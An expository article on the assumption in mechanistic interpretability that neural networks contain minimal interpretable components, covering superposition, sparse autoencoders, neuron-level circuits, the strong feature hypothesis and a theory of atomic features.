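# The assumption that neural networks contain minimal interpretable components

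## What the assumption says

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works in terms of its internal parts. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are right. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out what those numbers compute.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats decomposition, the division of a network into parts that people can study separately, as the first step in reverse engineering the network. Anyone who takes that step assumes that the network has parts worth finding. The full assumption is that a network contains at least one small component that a person can understand by itself and that cannot usefully be divided further. A *component* here is any part of a network that someone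 proposes as a unit of explanation. It is *minimal* if removing any piece of it destroys its function or meaning.

Choosing the wrong component can undermine the rest of an analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who examines neurons one at a time in a network that stores information in combinations of neurons. Even a careful analysis will then show little. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers tend to settle on whichever level gave good results with their method, and ask them to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

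### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. The running total at each position in the text is called the *residual stream*.

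Layers contain *attention heads* and blocks of *neurons*. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds a transformed version to the stream. A block of neurons works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

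A network's *weights* are multipliers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers that the weights produce on a particular input. An *activation vector* is the list of activations at one place in the network, such as all the neurons of one layer.

An activation vector with m entries is a point in an m-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of the entries, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis. Whether the axes are worth studying depends on the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply any invertible transformation to a vector that represents a word, then undo it in the weights that read the vector. The model would be exactly the same, but the coordinates would be entirely different. The same is true of the residual stream,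 so there is no obvious reason to study its individual coordinates. There is more reason to study individual neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call axes like these a *privileged basis*.

### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Most researchers model it as a direction in activation space, but they define it differently. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions. One counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". Another counts only properties that humans can understand, which leaves out any property a network has learned but people have not discovered. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably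 dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of representation that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. This definition leaves open whether anything in a real network meets it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, by contrast, call any subspace of the representation a feature and leave its meaning to be established by experiment. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists a formal definition of features among the open problems.

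A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Minimality has become part of this definition too. For example, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network responsible for a task. Researchers usually check such a claim through *ablation*, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value such as its average, and measuring what changes.

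### How the assumption entered the field

The classic statement comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay by a group at OpenAI who had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
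- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Olah and colleagues modeled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They said their own claims were speculative, and meant them partly as advice about how to look at networks. Their evidence for universality was anecdotal, and they thought circuits research could survive if universality were false, though researchers would then have to study a few important models one by one. They did not say the research could survive if the claims about features or circuits were false.

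The essay already reported the difficulty that some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. A neuron that responds to only one thing is *monosemantic*. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The essay expressed hope that such networks could be "unfolded" into ones with pure features.

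Two years later, Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the field needs separable parts. He based the argument on a comparison with compiled computer programs, which engineers sometimes have to understand without the source code. The network's weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

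Olah argues that nobody can understand a large network by working through its inputs and outputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. A program's code avoids this problem because it is a finite description of what the program does on every input. But an instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the variables stand for. An engineer must therefore divide a program's memory into variables, and an interpretability researcher must likewise divide a network's activations into pieces that make sense independently. Olah allows an exception for some very simple transformers, where one can describe every operation directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

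This is a persuasive account of what the method requires, but it gives much less reason to think that networks meet the requirement. An engineer studying a compiled program is recovering variables that a programmer once wrote in readable form, whereas a trained network never had source code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states the missing premise as the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Critics doubt this premise. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that the existence of specific processes humans can grasp is only an assumption.

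### Four strengths of the claim

People who defend or attack the assumption often have different claims in mind. At least four are in circulation:

- **Existence.** At least one minimal, interpretable component exists somewhere in the network.
- **Coverage.** Such components together account for everything the network does.
- **Uniqueness.** Only one such complete set exists.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of component, for example a direction in activation space, is the right one in every layer and every network.

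Uniqueness as stated here includes coverage, and coverage includes existence. Uniformity comes last because it generalises over all networks, but it neither follows from uniqueness nor implies it. Every layer could consist of directions even if no single list of them were correct. Uniformity also differs from the universality claim in "Zoom In", that the *same* features recur across networks, because two networks could both consist of directions without sharing any.

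Most of the field's successes require only that some minimal interpretable components exist, not that the whole network is made of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow behaviours such as indirect object identification, where a small language model, GPT-2 Small, completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Researchers traced this behaviour to attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. That result holds whether or not the rest of GPT-2 Small can be broken down in the same way. Detecting or steering a single concept requires even less, since a direction can be used for either without being minimal.

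Coverage matters to the camp that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls ambitious, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, while a pragmatic camp wants targeted interventions. For example, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components and require that these be faithful to the original weights, so a method that explained half the network would not meet this requirement. Safety audits can also need coverage. To show that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, an auditor has to know that the inventory of mechanisms is complete.

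Anyone who treats a list of components as *the* concepts of a model, counts them, or matches them one by one with another model's components assumes that the list is unique. Joshi and colleagues think this claim regularly goes beyond the evidence, because the usual method for finding features produces a basis that describes the data well but doesn't show that it is the only one. The term *canonical units*, used in later debates, refers to a hypothetical set of components that would be unique, complete and indivisible.

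A researcher who applies one standard tool to every layer of every model relies on uniformity. "Zoom In" also asserts uniformity, since its opening claim, taken literally, is about neural networks in general. Hu and colleagues see no reason to assume it in advance. In their view, some phenomena may need to be explained by single neurons, and others by circuits, the geometry of activity across many units, or how that activity develops over time.

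### How it can fail

The function may not sit in any one place. Hu and colleagues cite a precedent from neuroscience, in which experimenters could still tell what task an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after excluding every individually selective neuron from the analysis. The assumption can still hold when a function is spread over many neurons, because a single direction is also spread over many neurons. It is in doubt only if the function stays spread out under every reasonable way of dividing the network.

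A network could also have minimal parts that people can't interpret. It can always be divided into single weights, but a reader learns nothing from them. Adversarial examples are a more interesting case. These are images with changes too slight for people to see that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Bereska and Gavves mention the interpretation that these changes exploit genuine features that are useful to the network but opaque to humans.

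A part can also be interpretable without being minimal. InceptionV1 has a detector for dog heads in any orientation, and Olah and colleagues found that it draws on separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. "Dog head" and "dog head facing left" are both good descriptions, so a researcher can't decide when to stop dividing a part by considering only whether it is interpretable.

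Finally, several incompatible sets of parts may fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence about a network picks out an *equivalence class*, a group of explanations that no available test can distinguish. A component is *identifiable* if the evidence fixes it uniquely, and much of the dispute about uniqueness is over whether features are identifiable.

Rival decompositions of a network refute the claim that its minimal components are unique, but not the claim that they exist. A single function that nobody can localise is enough to refute the claim that these components cover everything the network does. The claim that they exist is refuted only if every candidate component in the network fails.

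### Three features in two dimensions

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the smallest clear example, which fits on a sheet of paper.

Take a layer with two coordinates and three features to store. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the origin, at 120 degrees to one another:

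w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of any two of the arrows (multiply matching coordinates and add) is −0.5, and the product of each with itself is 1. The layer stores the features by multiplying each arrow by its feature's strength and adding the results, which gives the hidden vector h. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the product of h with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU.

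| Active features | Hidden vector h | Products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is perfect. When two are active, each reduces the other to half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and no readout can distinguish that input from an empty one.

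How much error this causes depends on how often features occur together. If each is active independently on 1 input in 100, then about 99 of every 100 inputs with anything active have exactly one active feature, so the layer can represent a third feature with little error. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training when given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

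Neither coordinate is a sensible unit in this layer. The first equals the strength of feature 1 minus half the strength of each of the others, so a value of 0.5 can mean feature 1 alone at half strength or features 1 and 2 together at full strength. The second is positive for feature 2, negative for feature 3, and zero when both are equally active. Ablating a coordinate doesn't isolate a feature either. Setting the first to zero erases feature 1 but also weakens the readout of the other two to 0.75. Setting the second to zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

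Polysemantic coordinates do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, one on each axis. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both features, but the feature directions still do not overlap, and rotating back restores one feature per coordinate. No rotation can give each of three features in a plane its own coordinate. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, and require that a single decoder can recover the features to within a stated error.

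### Sparse autoencoders

The toy layer has three arrows by construction. In a real network, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. The standard tool for estimating them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, small network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list is called the *dictionary*, and each entry is a *latent*, which may or may not match a real feature of the network.

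In its basic form an SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector a,

encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

decoder: â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes one number per latent. The ReLU keeps these numbers from going negative, and the bias b_enc can act as a threshold that holds a latent at zero until the evidence for it is strong enough. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds them up with a constant offset b_dec, and so produces â, an approximation of the original vector. There are usually many more latents than entries in a. Training minimises

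loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. This error alone would be easy to minimize, since so many latents can be combined in countless ways to rebuild a vector. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activity of the latents and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Researchers also have to fix the length of the dictionary's directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latent values smaller.

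Bereska and Gavves describe the aim as finding the true, disentangled features. The loss, however, rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, in the hope that real features will achieve it. It has no term for whether the features are true, whether they are meaningful to humans, or what the original network does with its activations.

In the toy layer, a dictionary of the true features can have a higher loss than a larger dictionary. Suppose each feature is either absent or at full strength. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the hidden vector is w₁ + w₂, which has length 1 and points directly away from w₃. A dictionary with the three true directions needs two latents to rebuild this vector, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with six directions, the three true ones and their opposites, can rebuild every possible input exactly with at most one active latent, for a penalty of at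 most λ. If two features are ever active together, the six-entry dictionary has the lower loss, and half of its latents stand for combinations such as "1 and 2 together", even though the layer was built to hold three features.

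## The view that neurons and attention heads are the units

The architecture fixes a network's neurons and attention heads before training begins, so a researcher can list them all, and remove any of them, without training a second network. An SAE's dictionary, by contrast, depends on choices such as its size and sparsity penalty. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 SAE latents for the same model, a total that comes from the decision to use about 16,000 latents for each of its 26 layers.

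Because each neuron has its own non-linear function, features that share a neuron can interfere with each other. If one feature contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −3, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, which erases the first feature's contribution. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this interference, so training may favour this arrangement. Attention heads are similarly separate, since each head computes its attention weights independently of the others in its layer.

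The directions that SAEs find typically combine very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, this produces circuits that either are too large to work with or don't separate behavior on one input from general behavior.

### Interpretable units in vision networks

The best early evidence came from image models. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They treated each filter, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, as a unit. For each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 1%. They then measured how much those regions overlapped with the regions where a separate model detected each of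 1,825 concepts.

The filters matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. An overlap of only 4% was enough to count as a match, but a filter with 9% overlap with airplanes could still distinguish airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different set of images. The network's training labels were for scenes, such as airfields and hangars, and did not include "airplane".

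Bau and colleagues then tested whether the network used these filters. They ranked them by how much the removal of each one reduced accuracy on a given scene. For ski resorts, the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave the following results:

| Filters removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
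|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's performance on this scene therefore depended mostly on 20 filters, and the pattern held on average for the other scenes. In a second network, which generates pictures of churches, removing 20 "tree" units erased more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky.

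These experiments are good evidence that interpretable units can have causal effects, but weaker evidence that the single unit is the minimal component, because the large effects came from removing or activating groups of units. Many units can also match one concept. *GAN Dissection* (2018) found that 65 of the 512 units in one layer of an image generator matched sofas.

Olah and colleagues argued in more detail that single neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. When they rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. They also set the weights by hand to implement the algorithm they thought the neurons used, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They could not rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates the neurons.

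### Induction heads

The best-known example of an interpretable attention head is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

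1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives high weight to positions where the preceding token was "cat". This leads it to "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into its output, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

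The same procedure works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help with prediction. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, which they measured as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved sharply at the same point in training as induction heads formed, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They call the evidence strong and causal for small models without neuron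 blocks, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

An induction head is a good candidate for an interpretable component, but whether it is minimal depends on what one wants to explain. Different weights determine where the head attends and what it copies, so a researcher can describe those two operations separately. The head needs both to complete patterns. It also depends on a head in an earlier layer, so the pair is the smallest mechanism for the whole behaviour. "Induction" may be an incomplete description, since Olsson and colleagues found that the same heads contribute to more abstract pattern completion. Other computations may be spread across several heads.

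### Neurons with several meanings

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars is a problem for this view only if the two have nothing relevant in common. To check, Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the neuron. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of a subtle shared shape.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer language model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that ask a web server for a page) and Korean text.

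To see how typical such neurons were, one of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and SAE latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. The examples covered the full range of each unit's activity, because many neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only the inputs that activate them most. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The median for latents was 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample contained only 162 neurons and latents, and the model was tiny.

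Bricken and colleagues also argue that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. They imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together. Assume the features are equally common and each predicts a different next token. The standard training loss for language models is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token.

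- If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favours polysemantic neurons, which weakens the argument that non-linear functions push features into separate neurons. This also means that preventing superposition would not be enough to make neurons interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues report seeing this in models trained to keep very few neurons active. Limiting the number of connections may work better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports neurons that match natural concepts in networks with few connections, though these networks lose some capability.

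Ordinary language models contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The main example in Feucht and Bau's overview, *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), is a study by Gurnee and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers restricted to one neuron or a few. In the middle layers, they found neurons that each represented a single property, such as text being Python code. In early layers, they found polysemantic neurons that responded to many unrelated short phrases. If that pattern is general, neurons could be reasonable units in some layers and poor ones in others, which would count against uniformity.

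### Whether selective neurons matter

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may contribute little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They gave every unit a selectivity score:

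selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although this was mostly due to the early layers. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes and that features such as edges or fur might behave differently.

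Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but thought overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the class that each unit affected most, they found that selective units did matter more.

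This answers much of the objection, but single-unit ablation has another weakness. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so both will look unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain why ablation studies disagree. It also points out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

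### The parallel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar debate decades earlier. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small number of highly selective neurons. Researchers later put more weight on *population coding*, in which many cells carry information jointly. Hu and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking what activates each neuron to asking how a whole population organises information.

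In the prefrontal cortex, an animal's task remains readable even after experimenters exclude every neuron selective for the task. A made-up case with two neurons shows how this is possible. An animal performs task A or task B after seeing cue X or cue Y, with all four combinations equally common. Neuron 1 fires for A with X and for B with Y. Neuron 2 fires whenever the cue is X. Each neuron fires half the time in either task, so neither reveals the task by itself. Together they do, because the task is A if both fire or neither does, and B if exactly one fires.

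Selective neurons remain relevant despite population coding. Hu and colleagues note that interventions later confirmed that face-selective neurons have a causal role in face perception. Some famous cases remain disputed. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues later compared these with a neuron for Spider-Man in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Feucht and Bau mention that a co-author of the 2005 study now doubts that line of work.

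### Neurons against SAE latents

Two recent comparisons in language models reached different conclusions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tested whether neurons or latents better explain how the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2 recall facts. For each fact, they removed the most relevant neurons or latents and measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer. Removing latents from the residual stream after the neuron block lowered that probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. They also had another language model predict when each unit would be active. Its predictions matched the latents' activity with an average score of about 0.6, four times the score for neurons.

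Some of the difference in effect between latents and neurons may come from the method. The residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers, so a latent there can affect more than a neuron can. Latents that Chen and colleagues took from the neurons' own activations had a somewhat smaller effect, though still well above that of neurons. When they removed a latent, they replaced the original activations with the SAE's approximation, whose errors could also lower the probability. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids this problem by adding the error back. Neither the choice of the residual stream nor the approximation error explains the gap in interpretability.

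The strongest recent defence of neurons is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. They argue that earlier circuit studies were wrong to compare SAEs with the outputs of neuron blocks. By that point a further set of weights has mixed the neurons together, and the coordinates are not a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves.

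Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the top-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average values. They scored the resulting circuit as follows:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the model's average preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, and in the full model. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and the fully ablated model's is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse test, removing only the circuit, which should destroy the preference.

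Using neuron activations instead of block outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating contributions, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching SAE latents.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But the "state" group had no effect on the top answer.

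The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A small set of neurons can reproduce a behaviour even if each also does unrelated things on other inputs, and the agreement test covers only four sentence templates. Arora and colleagues therefore show that neurons can form compact circuits, which is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one meaning. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them.

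## The view that sparse linear features are the units

There is more than one way to group neurons. A researcher can list the neurons that matter for a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did, or combine many neurons into a direction in activation space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks store features as such directions, and an activation vector is the sum of the features present in the input:

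f(x) = A z(x)

Here x is an input, and f(x) is the vector of d activations that the network computes from it. Each of the M columns of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. The list z(x) gives the strength of each feature in x. For any input, at most K of its M numbers are above zero, and the rest are zero. In the toy layer with three arrows, d is 2, M is 3, and an input with only feature 1 has z = (1, 0, 0).

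On its own, the equation rules out almost nothing. If M is as large as the number of inputs, each activation vector can have its own column, and the equation holds for any network with K = 1. The hypothesis is stronger if it also requires that the network can read the features back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that a layer represents features linearly from the claim that the next layer can access them linearly. It proves that even when both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a complete dictionary could be extremely long.

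### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that people use the term "linear representation hypothesis" to mean different things. The weak form holds that some or many features are directions, and the strong form holds that all or nearly all of them are. Much work on SAEs also makes what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. The *strong feature hypothesis* combines this assumption with the strong form. If this hypothesis is true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe what the network computes.

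Smith stresses that linearity and interpretability are logically independent. A network could store everything as directions and still be hard to understand. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times a step in a program has run. A network might devote a direction to such a counter, but that direction would correspond to nothing in the input or output, and only someone who already understood the procedure could interpret it. A network could also store a familiar concept in some form other than a direction.

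When researchers evaluate SAEs, a loop counter would score badly for interpretability even if it were a real unit of the computation. High scores for other latents don't show that directions account for the whole network.

Smith considers the weak form well supported and the stronger claims probably false. One worry is that a longer list of features can be a worse explanation. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle", and so fail to show that the network combines a colour with a shape. Another worry is that information can affect what a system does without being stored as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a deep search favoured it, and no part of the program may represent that reason.

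### Early results from large dictionaries

The strong feature hypothesis was attractive because SAEs had worked better than many people expected. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The dictionary they concentrated on, which had 4,096 latents, included separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, most of which could not be seen in the activity of single neurons. Artificially activating a latent changed the model's output in predictable ways, and similar latents appeared in different models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

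Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though they thought the similarity of features across models favoured the first view. In its public summary of the work, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

The company then applied the method to a larger, commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. They speculated that the model might contain orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

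If the list of features was merely too short, a larger SAE could fix it. This encouraged researchers to hope they could list every feature in a model and check each for danger, a strategy Elhage and colleagues had already proposed. But SAEs that differed only in their random starting values learned different latents, and larger SAEs often replaced one broad latent with several narrower ones (*feature splitting*). Experiments that combined latents from different dictionaries (SAE stitching) or broke latents down further (meta-SAEs) gave researchers more reason to doubt that any dictionary was the right one.

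### A theory of atomic features

The strongest current reply is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026). It argues that a network can have one true set of features, called *atoms*, even though different SAEs learn different latents.

They assume that f(x) = A z(x) holds exactly for every input, with at most K features active. They also require the directions to be distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. This means that for any list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the vector Av must be at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Two different lists with at most K active features each therefore never produce the same activation vector, because their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and A cannot map it to zero. The toy layer meets this requirement for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because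 its three arrows add up to zero.

The theory also requires the inputs to be varied enough, a condition that Peng and colleagues call *K-richness*. For any K features, the combinations of strengths they take on inputs where no other features are active must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, this means that the ratio between the strengths of every pair of features must take infinitely many values on such inputs.

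Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with rivals that meet the same requirement of distinct directions. A rival counts as *efficient* if it satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- It has M entries and uses at most K at a time, like the atomic dictionary.
- It uses fewer than K entries at a time, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M entries and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

Peng and colleagues prove that if the features are K-rich, the only efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly is the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary can use fewer active entries, and one with fewer total entries must use at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. For example, if a network has 100,000 atoms with at most 50 active at a time, an exact dictionary with 99,999 entries will need 100 or more active entries on some inputs.

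The case K = 2 shows why a rival of the same size must contain the same atoms. Any two atoms span a plane, and richness ensures that the activation vectors on that plane point in infinitely many directions. The rival has only finitely many pairs of entries, so one pair must span the plane. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in a line along atom 1. The rival's pairs that span these two planes must share an entry that points along that line. The rival therefore contains atom 1, and the same argument works for every other atom. For smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues use a counting argument. If a rival used fewer than 2K entries at a time, each atom could be paired with a different entry, so the rival would need at least M entries after all. They checked their theoretical results with the proof checker Lean.

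The theorem doesn't apply to the toy layer, where a dictionary with six directions beat the three true ones, so the two results don't conflict. Each feature in that example was either absent or at full strength, which violates richness. The six-entry dictionary also contained pairs of exactly opposite directions, which the theorem doesn't allow.

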